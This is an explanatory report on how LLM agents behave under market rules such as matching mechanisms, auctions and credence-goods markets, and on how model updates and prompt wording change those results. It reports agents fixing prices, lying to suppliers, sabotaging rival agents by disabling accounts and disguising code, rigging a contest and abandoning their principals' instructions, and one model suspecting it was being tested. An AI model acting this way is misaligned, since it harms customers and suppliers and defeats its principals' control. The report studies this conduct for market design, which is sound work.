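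Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested these two rules, three others and two forms of free negotiation. In each run, five agents applied for five jobs, five high school places or five nursery places. The researchers ran every combination 100 times with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and five sets of preferences, for 21,000 matchings in all. Every agent had access to everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies easier to find. Under the five formal rules, only the applicants made decisions. In free negotiation, agents on both sides exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds.

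A matching is *stable* if no applicant and school (or employer) would both prefer each other to the match they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86 percent of the time in every setting. Negotiation between randomly paired agents did so at most 60 percent of the time. When applicants could choose whom to contact, negotiation produced a stable matching less than 70 percent of the time in most settings, but 99 or 100 percent of the time in three. Negotiation can work as well as a formal rule, but only for some sets of preferences, which a designer may not know in advance.

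The agents mostly responded to incentives as the theory predicts. Nearly all were honest under deferred acceptance and under *random serial dictatorship*, a strategy-proof rule that lets applicants choose in random order from the places left. Agents often lied under the Boston mechanism, and those who did tended to get better places.

The exception was *top trading cycles*, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. It is strategy-proof, but the truth-telling rates of Gemini's agents were mostly only 70 to 90 percent. The agents were generally more honest under *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, which isn't strategy-proof. That rule repeats deferred acceptance after removing claims that displace someone else without helping the applicant who makes them. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, so a designer choosing between these two rules to encourage honesty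 would pick a different one depending on which model was tested.

In a comparable experiment with human subjects, about 55 percent were honest under deferred acceptance and about 70 percent under the efficiency-adjusted version. The agents averaged 95 and 87 percent, respectively, so they were more honest than people under both rules, but the ranking of the two rules was reversed.

Some agents named the mechanism they faced, or its best strategy, although their instructions mentioned neither. Economists have written about deferred acceptance since 1962, so the models' training data probably included some of that work. A new rule would have no such literature, so agents might be less honest under it, even if it is strategy-proof.

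*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) likewise found that truthfulness depends on the model. It also points to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which limits strategy-proofness. Roughly, if there are three or more possible outcomes and participants may rank them in any way, no reasonable rule is strategy-proof unless one participant dictates the result. Designers can therefore make a rule strategy-proof only in restricted settings, such as a single-item auction.

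### The same auction in two formats

In a *second-price sealed-bid auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid one's true value. If a painting is worth $30 to a bidder, bidding $25 instead of $30 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30, in which case the bidder misses a profitable purchase. An *ascending clock* auction splits the same reasoning into smaller decisions. The price rises, bidders decide at each price whether to stay, and the last one left pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out.

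*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared the sealed and clock formats with three bidders whose values ranged from $0 to $49. Average bids were too low in the sealed format with all four models, and closer to the true value in the clock format.

| Model | Sealed bid: average shortfall | Clock: average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
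| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

The agents' written plans suggest why the sealed format went badly. The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bid but not when they pay someone else's. This mistake is harder to make in the clock format because, while the price is below the bidder's value, leaving earns nothing and staying cannot lead to a loss. The bidder doesn't need to think about what rivals might do.

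Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made mistakes, because more capable ones already bid close to their true value and a clock auction could hardly improve their bids. Switching formats may therefore help a platform little unless some of its users have older or cheaper agents.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, also found smaller errors in clock auctions, for every model with enough data. They then tried two closing rules in an eBay-style auction. Bidders placed 63 percent of the decisive bids in the last period when the auction ended at a fixed time, and 7 percent when late bids extended it. Human bidders also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed end, than in early Amazon auctions, which had extensions. In both auction studies only the bidders were agents, so neither shows how sellers' agents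 would set a starting price or choose a format.

### The double auction with agents and with people

A rule may also work well with people but less well with agents. Struski and colleagues tested this by recreating a double auction that Smith ran with human traders in 1962, in which the competitive price is $2. They measured how much prices typically differed from $2. For Smith's traders, the difference fell from 11.8 percent of the competitive price (about 24 cents) in the first round to 3.5 percent (about 7 cents) in the fifth.

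They ran ten markets with each of three models. Prices moved steadily closer to $2 only with GPT-5.4 mini, whose deviation fell from 27.6 percent to 11.7 percent, which is roughly where the human traders had started. With GPT-5.4, the deviation went up and down and ended at 15.6 percent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 24.7 percent in the first round and 28.1 percent in the last.

The models differed most in when their agents closed a deal. Gemini's agents typically accepted an offer once the gap between the best bid and the best ask had narrowed to about 50 cents, while GPT-5.4's usually waited until almost no gap was left. Once one side of the market had made the opening offer, almost every GPT-5.4 agent on the other side began with the worst price it could accept, giving up its whole profit. The software chose at random who moved first, so chance could affect how buyers and sellers divided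 the gains.

Smith's figures come from a single session, so they are a weak benchmark, and the agents might have converged with more rounds. But a market that takes longer to converge wastes gains from trade in the meantime. Stock exchanges and electricity markets use double auctions partly because they work so well with human traders, but that record is little evidence of how well they would work with GPT-5.4.

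### When sellers know more than buyers

A driver usually can't tell whether a car needed a new gearbox, even after paying for one. Economists call such services *credence goods*. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) simulated a market for them with four agents acting for sellers and four acting for customers.

Each customer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The big treatment costs the seller 6 and solves both kinds of problem, while the small one costs 2 and solves only the small kind. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away gets 1.6. Sellers post their prices first and learn what each customer's problem is after the customer arrives.

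Erlei compared three sets of rules:

- With *no institution*, a seller can provide the small treatment and charge for the big one.
- Under *verifiability*, the customer can see which treatment the seller provided, so the seller must charge the price posted for it. It may still be the wrong treatment.
- Under *liability*, the seller must solve the problem, but can still overcharge.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role in 40 simulated markets per condition. Every customer visited a seller when the market had liability, but none did when it had verifiability or no institution.

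The customers stayed away because they could expect to do worse by visiting. If a seller charges 7 and the customer expects always to get the small treatment, which works half the time, the expected payoff from visiting is 5 − 7 = −2, compared with 1.6 from staying away. Under liability, the same price yields 10 − 7 = 3. Standard theory predicts that customers would visit sellers under all three rules, because competition would either push prices low enough or lead sellers to choose prices that remove the incentive to cheat. The sellers' agents competed less than the theory predicts. Even under liability, customers and profit-maximising sellers each received 12 of the total gain of 24, whereas theory predicts 20 for the customers.

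Changing the sellers' goals did not bring the customers back. Without liability, sellers told to maximise the total gain would have treated customers honestly, but customers couldn't see these instructions and still stayed away. With liability, the same sellers overcharged, since overcharging moves money from one side to the other without reducing the total. In separate experiments with human customers, disclosing such goals made markets much more efficient. Requiring sellers to disclose their agents' goals might therefore also help in markets with agents on both sides, but nobody tested this.

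Human markets responded to the rules in the same direction but much less strongly. About two thirds of human customers visited a human seller when the market had no institution or had verifiability, compared with 78 percent under liability. From the human results alone, a designer would have correctly concluded that liability helps and verifiability doesn't, but would have had no reason to expect the market to collapse without liability.

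The extreme figures of 0 and 100 percent are less conclusive than they look, because all forty markets used copies of one model facing the same problem. This is closer to repeating one customer's decision many times than to observing forty different groups of people. Erlei chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, because the others he tried had trouble following the game. A slightly more trusting model could have traded under all three rules.

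### Would a ban on communication stop price fixing?

Sellers can profit by agreeing to keep prices high. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 shows why banning messages between sellers' agents may not be enough to prevent this. Three to eight agents sold the same product, with the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the simplest version of this setup, which economists call a *Bertrand* game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

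When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The experimenters then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

A public board can keep prices high even when sellers exchange no messages. Suppose three sellers each have a cost of 10 per sale, charge 15 and share the customers equally. Each earns an average of about 1.67 per customer in the market. If one cuts its price to 14 and the others don't notice, it wins all the customers and earns 4 on each. If the others match the cut immediately, it earns only about 1.33. Sellers therefore have less reason to cut prices when rivals can see and match the cuts quickly.

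Similar agents may make the same choice without even watching each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave a branch of their shared code exactly the same name. Sellers that use the same model and pay the same wholesale price might likewise settle on the same retail price independently.

A ban on messages would therefore stop open agreements but leave sellers other ways to reach the same price. It could also make price coordination harder to detect, because a regulator would no longer find messages about price floors. A designer could try other rules, such as showing prices to buyers but not to rival sellers, or showing them to rivals only after a delay. These rules are harder to enforce, since a seller can send an agent that poses as a buyer.

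However, the experiment doesn't show that a ban is useless. If a ban lowered the common price from 18 to 12, customers would benefit greatly even though every seller still charged the same. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion either, because sellers with equal costs also charge equal prices under perfect competition. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but does not report how high the matched prices were, which model the agents used or how many runs there were.

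High prices don't prove collusion either. Struski and colleagues warn that agents may fail to reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding. With GPT-5.4 mini, the average price in their double auction stayed above $2 in all five rounds. A pretest of a communication ban should therefore have at least three conditions: sellers with a private channel, sellers who can see only each other's prices, and sellers who can see neither messages nor prices. The third is a baseline for the other two because it shows what the agents charge when they can't coordinate.

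### Which findings repeat?

The table sorts the main findings by how widely they hold across models.

| Finding | Models tested | Does it repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents favour the first offer (*Magentic Marketplace*) | Several | Yes, with all of them |
| More search results lower consumer welfare (*Magentic Marketplace*) | Several | Yes, but the loss ranges from 4 to 65 percent |
| Clocks reduce bidding errors (Zhu and colleagues; Shah and colleagues) | Four in one study, up to five in the other | Yes, where models make errors and there is enough data |
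| Deferred acceptance is more stable than negotiation (Hoshino and colleagues) | Two | Yes, in nearly all settings |
| Agents resist manipulative descriptions (*Magentic Marketplace*) | Several | No, some lose every payment |
| Top trading cycles brings more honesty than efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (Hoshino and colleagues) | Two | No, the two models disagree |
| Double-auction prices converge (Struski and colleagues) | Three | No, only partly and with one model |
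| Trade requires liability (Erlei) | One | Unknown, one study |
| A fixed closing time causes late bidding (Shah and colleagues) | One | Unknown with other models, but people do the same |
| Sellers match prices without messages (Anthropic) | Not stated | Unknown, one study |

A finding that repeats across models may still depend on the software they all ran in. For example, every model preferred first offers, but all were tested in the same marketplace, with the same way of delivering messages. Agents that received offers in batches might behave differently. The evidence for clocks comes from two studies that share authors and several models, so the studies are not fully independent.

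The best-supported conclusion is that agents do better when a central procedure collects their bids or rankings than when they have to make deals in pairs. Chupilkin's call market was more efficient than bilateral bargaining with all four models, and deferred acceptance was more stable than negotiation in almost every setting with two models. These experiments came from different researchers and involved different goods, rules and measures of success. The evidence for choosing between two centralised rules is much weaker, and which rule does better often depends on the model.

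## Do the findings last when the models are updated?

The results of a test on AI agents are about the particular models tested, and developers replace their models every few months. The resulting change in agents' behaviour is called *version drift*, and it can happen in three ways. A provider can alter a model without changing its name, which is called a *silent update*. A developer can release a new model that its users move to. Or users can switch to another developer's model, which changes the agents in a market even if no company has released anything.

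### Changes behind a fixed name

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises an early demonstration of drift, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they put the same questions to the same version twice, the answers differed 2.8 or 7.0 percent of the time. A designer who repeats a market test needs a baseline of this kind, because two batches of runs will differ somewhat even if the model hasn't changed. The paper also describes a newer case in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

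*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such changes happened at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over batches of requests. They detected 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks, 1.3 at Microsoft's Azure and 0.8 at Chutes.

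If each model in a market changes about once a year, at random, the chance that a given model changes within six months of a test is about 39 percent. If the market relies on four models that change independently, the chance that at least one does is about 86 percent. But many of these changes may not affect trading. The detection method responds to new hardware as well as new training, and in laboratory trials it could detect a single step of additional training. It costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year, so a market operator could afford to use it to flag changes, but would then have to rerun the market to learn whether a change affects trading. The method works only where the provider discloses the probabilities, as was the case for 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway.

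### What a pinned snapshot fixes

A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. An *alias* is a name that the provider can redirect to newer versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. A designer who tested "deepseek-chat" at the start and end of that period would have tested different models under one name. Pinning a snapshot, which means requesting that exact version, avoids this.

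All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned model names, but none lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one the developer evaluated. A provider can also change parts of the system around the model, such as its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the routing that decides which model answers a request. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to a solution. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the files, so a researcher can check later that the files are identical.

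In one reported case, a pinned snapshot changed a great deal. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o evaluated other agents. The effect under study averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that only a silent update can plausibly explain this. But a fault in the experimenters' software could also produce eight exact zeros, so we can infer little from this single case about how often snapshots change.

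Pinning is also less useful in the market than in the test, because the designer no longer chooses the model name. Each firm chooses its own, and some will prefer an alias because it brings improvements automatically. People who shop through a chatbot may not be able to find out which version they are using. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API (the interface for other companies' software) disclosed which snapshot the chatbot ran on.

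Even a snapshot that never changes is available only for a limited time. Requests to a model fail once Anthropic retires it, and the company promises at least 60 days' notice for public models in *Model deprecations*. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models in Chupilkin's comparison of trading rules, from its own platforms on November 30, 2026. It had already retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which played every role in Erlei's market for credence goods, in October 2025. Nobody can now repeat either experiment in full through Anthropic's API. Partner platforms such as Amazon Bedrock sometimes keep a model for longer, and Anthropic says it will preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to reopen access one day. It acknowledges that researchers lose the ability to make comparisons in the meantime.

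A designer can make the test repeatable by using models whose weights are public and keeping a copy. But the results describe the market only if traders use those models too.

Drift is also abrupt when a provider retires a model. Every firm that still uses the model through that provider must replace it by the same date, and many will probably choose the one the provider recommends. If half the sellers in a market used the retired model, half would switch models within about two months, whereas in a market with human traders, newcomers replace experienced people a few at a time.

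### Price-fixing from one release to the next

The best public record of how market behaviour changes between model releases comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and tries to make as much money as possible in one simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

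Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own bank balance. The Arena's setup is broadly constant, which makes it useful for studying drift, though it isn't a pretest because it doesn't compare rules. The table tracks Anthropic's Claude models in the Arena.

| Model | Released (2026) | Rivals | Arena games | Price-fixing |
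|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | Unclear | Unclear | Formed a cartel |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Included Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Unclear | Yes, but less often than earlier models |
| Fable 5 | June | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | The only model to propose it |
| Opus 5 | July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six |
| Opus 5.5 | September | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

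Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, which Futurism and other outlets covered. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. In one case, it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". But in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Andon Labs called the model a step forward in alignment and found none of the lies about refunds or attempts to control competitors that it had seen in recent Claude models.

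Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial reversal. In five Arena games, Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also ran 24 other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The result is still inconclusive, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

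With Opus 5, the cartels became more frequent but didn't always last. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which the sellers bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. GPT-5.6 Sol then charged $2.14 itself, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched this price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management, which never intervened in such disputes.

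This cartel broke down almost immediately, but customers saved only one cent. The number of cartels can therefore be a poor guide to what customers pay. To find out whether a rule protects customers, a designer should compare prices with cost in each game, including games where the sellers never discuss prices.

The September report, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), found no collusion by any of the three models in four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time, so it did not simply lack the opportunity. Cartels formed in all six Opus 5 games and in none of the four Opus 5.5 games, a difference too large to put down to chance. If both models had the same tendency to collude, the six games with cartels would all be Opus 5 games only once in 210 times.

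Besides chance, the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 could come from their having different rivals, since a cartel needs at least two willing members. To isolate the effect of the model, Andon Labs would have to run both against the same rivals. Four games are also too few to show that Opus 5.5 never colludes. A model that colludes in a third of its games, as Opus 4.8 did in the other simulations, would have about a one-in-five chance of not colluding in any of four. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 suspected it was in a test, so some of the changes could also come from how models view the simulation.

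The five rows of the table therefore show no trend. A reader could have concluded in May that collusion was disappearing, in July that it was becoming universal, and in September that Anthropic had solved the problem. OpenAI's models show no trend either. GPT-5.5 refused every invitation in five games, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, and GPT-6 Sol stayed out of cartels in four games.

Other kinds of misconduct increased. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. Opus 5.5 refused to collude, but it once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. A platform that relied on the September results might relax its rules on communication between sellers, but it would have new reasons to let suppliers verify the quotes that buyers cite.

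### Conflicts and shared work

The Arena record has few games and changing rivals. Anthropic avoided both problems in an experiment it reported in August 2026, with 120 episodes per model and copies of a single model in each episode. Three agents had four hours to rewrite the same program, but each had instructions to use a different programming language. They did not know about one another at the start, and each had enough access to undo the others' work.

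With every model, agents soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs and disguised their own code as someone else's. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the episodes ended in a truce, often after agents had apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. But with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all.

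This matters for any market in which agents share a resource, such as a warehouse or a computing cluster. A designer who tested Opus 4.6 would conclude that the market needs an arbitrator from the start, while one who tested Mythos 5 might leave agents to settle disputes themselves. The truces did not prevent damage, though, because some came only after one Mythos agent had locked out the others and then relented.

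In a few episodes, the Mythos 5 agents invented their own rule. They agreed to hold a performance contest between the three programming languages, and the losers gave up their tasks. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. An observer who counted only peaceful endings would miss that one agent had shaped the contest to its advantage and that the other two had abandoned their principals' instructions.

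In Anthropic's second comparison, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a proposal, which had to be merged into the main version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 proposals respectively but merged few of them, because many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs.

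However, the newer models avoided conflicts by rarely touching one another's files, and had not become better at working together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its proposals. Every model produced bad games, and three ways of organising the agents made little difference.

Suppose a designer had considered a limit on the number of agents per project. The results for Opus 4.6 would support it, since the share of merged proposals fell steeply as groups grew. With Opus 4.8, the limit would look unnecessary, but the designer might want a rule that encourages agents to use one another's work. Sonnet 5 agents already did that without such a rule. The choice of rule would therefore change with each model, even though Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 were released less than five months apart.

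### Why greater capability does not settle the direction

Newer models are usually more capable, but that doesn't make drift predictable. Greater capability helps an agent carry out a plan, but it doesn't determine which plan the agent chooses. A seller that is good at tracking rivals' prices can maintain a cartel more easily, and can also pick the best moment to betray it. Likewise, Anthropic found that its Mythos models could both lock out rivals faster and negotiate better than older models. It concludes that cooperative behaviour and other capabilities vary independently.

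The vending results fit this view. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone and colluded in every Arena game. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 and never colluded. Higher profits did not always go with collusion, since GPT-6 Sol averaged the most of the three, $14,428, and did not collude either.

Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, explains that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, which cover cybersecurity and biology. Essentially the same model therefore formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs as Fable 5 and reached a truce in 98 percent of episodes as Mythos 5. Both results could reflect a readiness to make agreements with rivals, which helps when agents are destroying one another's work but harms customers when the agents are sellers. Even a steady change in one disposition could thus improve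 the outcome in one market and worsen it in another.

Two models can also behave alike for different reasons. Andon Labs observed that when Opus 4.8 refused an unethical action, it generally seemed to fear the consequences, such as a penalty programmed into the simulation. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than gains from collusion. Both might refuse to fix prices in a market where agents can report one another. If the designer then removed the reporting system, Opus 4.8 would lose its reason to refuse. A new release can therefore pass the old test and still respond differently to the next rule change.

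### Testing speed and release speed

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and versions 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 followed at intervals of 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, judging by the retirement dates it guarantees. A research project can hardly keep up with a new version about every eight weeks. Anthropic's own study appeared on August 13, only six weeks after the release of Sonnet 5, the newest model it included, but Opus 5 was already out. By early November the company had released newer versions of Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. Outside researchers usually need longer, and putting a rule into force takes longer still. The first spectrum auction took place about a year after Congress's decision. At its current pace, Anthropic would release about six versions of Opus in that time.

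Rerunning an existing test can be much faster. Andon Labs published its results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the days those models came out, because it only had to rerun a finished simulation. A market operator could do the same with its pretest. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) similarly proposes that firms building on other companies' models use automatic checks to block an update until it meets set standards. But a firm can block updates only to its own agents. If traders bring their own agents, the operator would need a rule requiring them to register new versions in advance, and silent updates would still get through.

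Users can switch to another developer's model even faster than developers release new ones. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol also earned over $5,000 more. A vending firm with these figures would have good reason to switch the same day. Such a switch can make collusion either more or less likely. Fable 5 proposed cartels in the Arena games and earned less than both its rivals, one of which joined the cartels while the other refused. A firm that replaced Fable 5 with the winner in June would therefore have chosen a model that either joined cartels or refused to. The operator would see prices change even though no new model had been released.

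### Would rules with provable properties drift less?

One could reply that designers should rely on theorems rather than on model habits that may disappear with the next release. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants, and the second-price auction is strategy-proof for bidders. The proofs don't depend on which model is used, so no update can make them false.

How much this helps depends on what the theorem guarantees. Some guarantees hold however the agents behave. In Chupilkin's markets, the software corrected any bid above a buyer's value, so no buyer could trade at a loss. A price cap works the same way. Strategy-proofness is a weaker protection because it makes honesty the best strategy but doesn't ensure that agents are honest. Gemini 2.5 Flash often misreported its preferences under top trading cycles, and Gemma 3 27B bid far too little in a second-price auction.

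Strategy-proof rules still have an advantage, because greater capability should push behaviour under them in a known direction. An agent that understands the rule better and pursues its principal's interest will be more honest, whichever models its rivals use. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models already bid close to their true values in sealed auctions. In price competition between sellers, however, the most profitable price depends on how rivals will react, so a more capable agent may decide either to undercut them or to cooperate with them.

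However, strategy-proofness protects only against agents who act alone. Suppose two bidders value a painting at $30 and $28. If both bid honestly in a second-price auction, the first wins and pays $28. If the second agrees to bid $1, the first pays only $1, and they can share the gain. The second bidder has no reason to break this agreement, because it would have to bid more than $30 to win and would then pay $30 for something worth $28 to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, could profit by undercutting its cartel by a cent. A second-price auction can thus make collusion more stable, and collusion is the behaviour that changed most between releases in Andon Labs' record. A designer who chooses this auction because honest bidding should survive the next update would still need to test every new model for collusion.

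## How much do the findings depend on instructions and on the software around the model?

Two firms can use the same model version and still send very different agents to a market, because each firm writes its own instructions and builds or buys its own scaffold. A designer running a pretest must also choose instructions and a scaffold. If another reasonable choice would have changed the result, the result reflects that choice as well as the rule being tested.

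### Two wordings of one instruction

*Prompt sensitivity* is how much an agent's behaviour changes with the wording of its instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed how large this effect can be in a market. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each firm paid 1 per unit, and the products differed slightly, so a firm that charged a little more than its rival lost only some of its customers. Both firms would charge 1.47 if each chose its most profitable price given the other's, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. The agents couldn't exchange messages and didn't know the demand formula. Before setting each price, an agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with the notes it had written for itself in the previous period.

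Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. One added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. With the reminder about lower prices, the average price in the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the wording about profitability, prices were considerably higher, sometimes above 1.92, and the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's.

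The two wordings seem to have changed what the agents paid attention to. The reminder gave them no new information, since agents with either version answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more. But those with the profitability wording wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers went back to an early point in a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence warning against price wars, and let it choose again. The price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

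It is hard to predict an instruction's effect by reading it. In theory, impatient sellers collude less because they care less about the future profits they would lose in a price war. Fish and colleagues therefore changed the second version to express a preference for early profits over later ones. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar test with DeepSeek-R1, but varied how far ahead each agent should maximise its profit. Two far-sighted agents charged 22 percent more than the competitive price, two short-sighted ones charged roughly the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 10 percent more. The two experiments used different models and different wording,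 so either difference could explain why impatience mattered in only one of them.

Wording can also affect the choice between two rules. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with the winner paying its own bid. Each agent earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value when the instructions included a reminder that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6 percent with a reminder that higher bids win more often. The seller therefore received about 77 percent of the value with the first reminder and 99 percent with the second. If the seller could switch to a second-price auction in which agents bid honestly, it would receive the full value. Switching would seem to raise revenue by 30 percent after a test with the first reminder, but by only about 1 percent after a test with the second.

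### Do newer models react less?

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but there is little evidence on whether they are less sensitive to wording. Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing game with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level. But they used only the wording about profitability, so the rerun can't show whether the gap between the two wordings has shrunk. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a more competitive framing lowered the upper quartile of GPT-5's collusion index from 1.02 to 0.48, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median stayed above 1 with both framings.

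The evidence on explicit prohibitions is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion. Their three models included GPT-5-mini, and the sellers chose quantities instead of prices. A platform that required sellers to tell their agents not to collude could therefore see the rule succeed in one test and fail in another.

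Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied bargaining instead of pricing. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a supplier's agent and a buyer's agent had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The instructions expressed each side's patience as a number. At 0.9, a profit of 100 is worth 90 if the deal comes one round later, and at 0.4 it is worth 40. Buyers received 71 percent of the surplus on average when their number was 0.9 and the supplier's was 0.4, and 40 percent when the numbers were reversed.

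Patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation explained by the experimental design in how the deal was split. The models' capability, the buyer's type and who made the first offer accounted for the remaining 10 percent. These proportions depend on how widely Liang and Xu varied each factor. Changing an agent's patience also changes its assigned preferences, as well as the wording of its instructions. Ideal negotiators would have reacted even more strongly to that change, with buyers receiving 91 and 13 percent.

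Still, the firm that writes the instructions can choose this number freely. A bargaining round between AI agents takes seconds, so the patience in the prompt need not match the firm's true patience. Liang and Xu calculated which number would have served a firm best if its true patience was 0.9. The true number was best on average for sellers with all nine models, but with five of the models, buyers did better with a lower number. A designer who knew every firm's true patience would still not know what the firms had told their agents.

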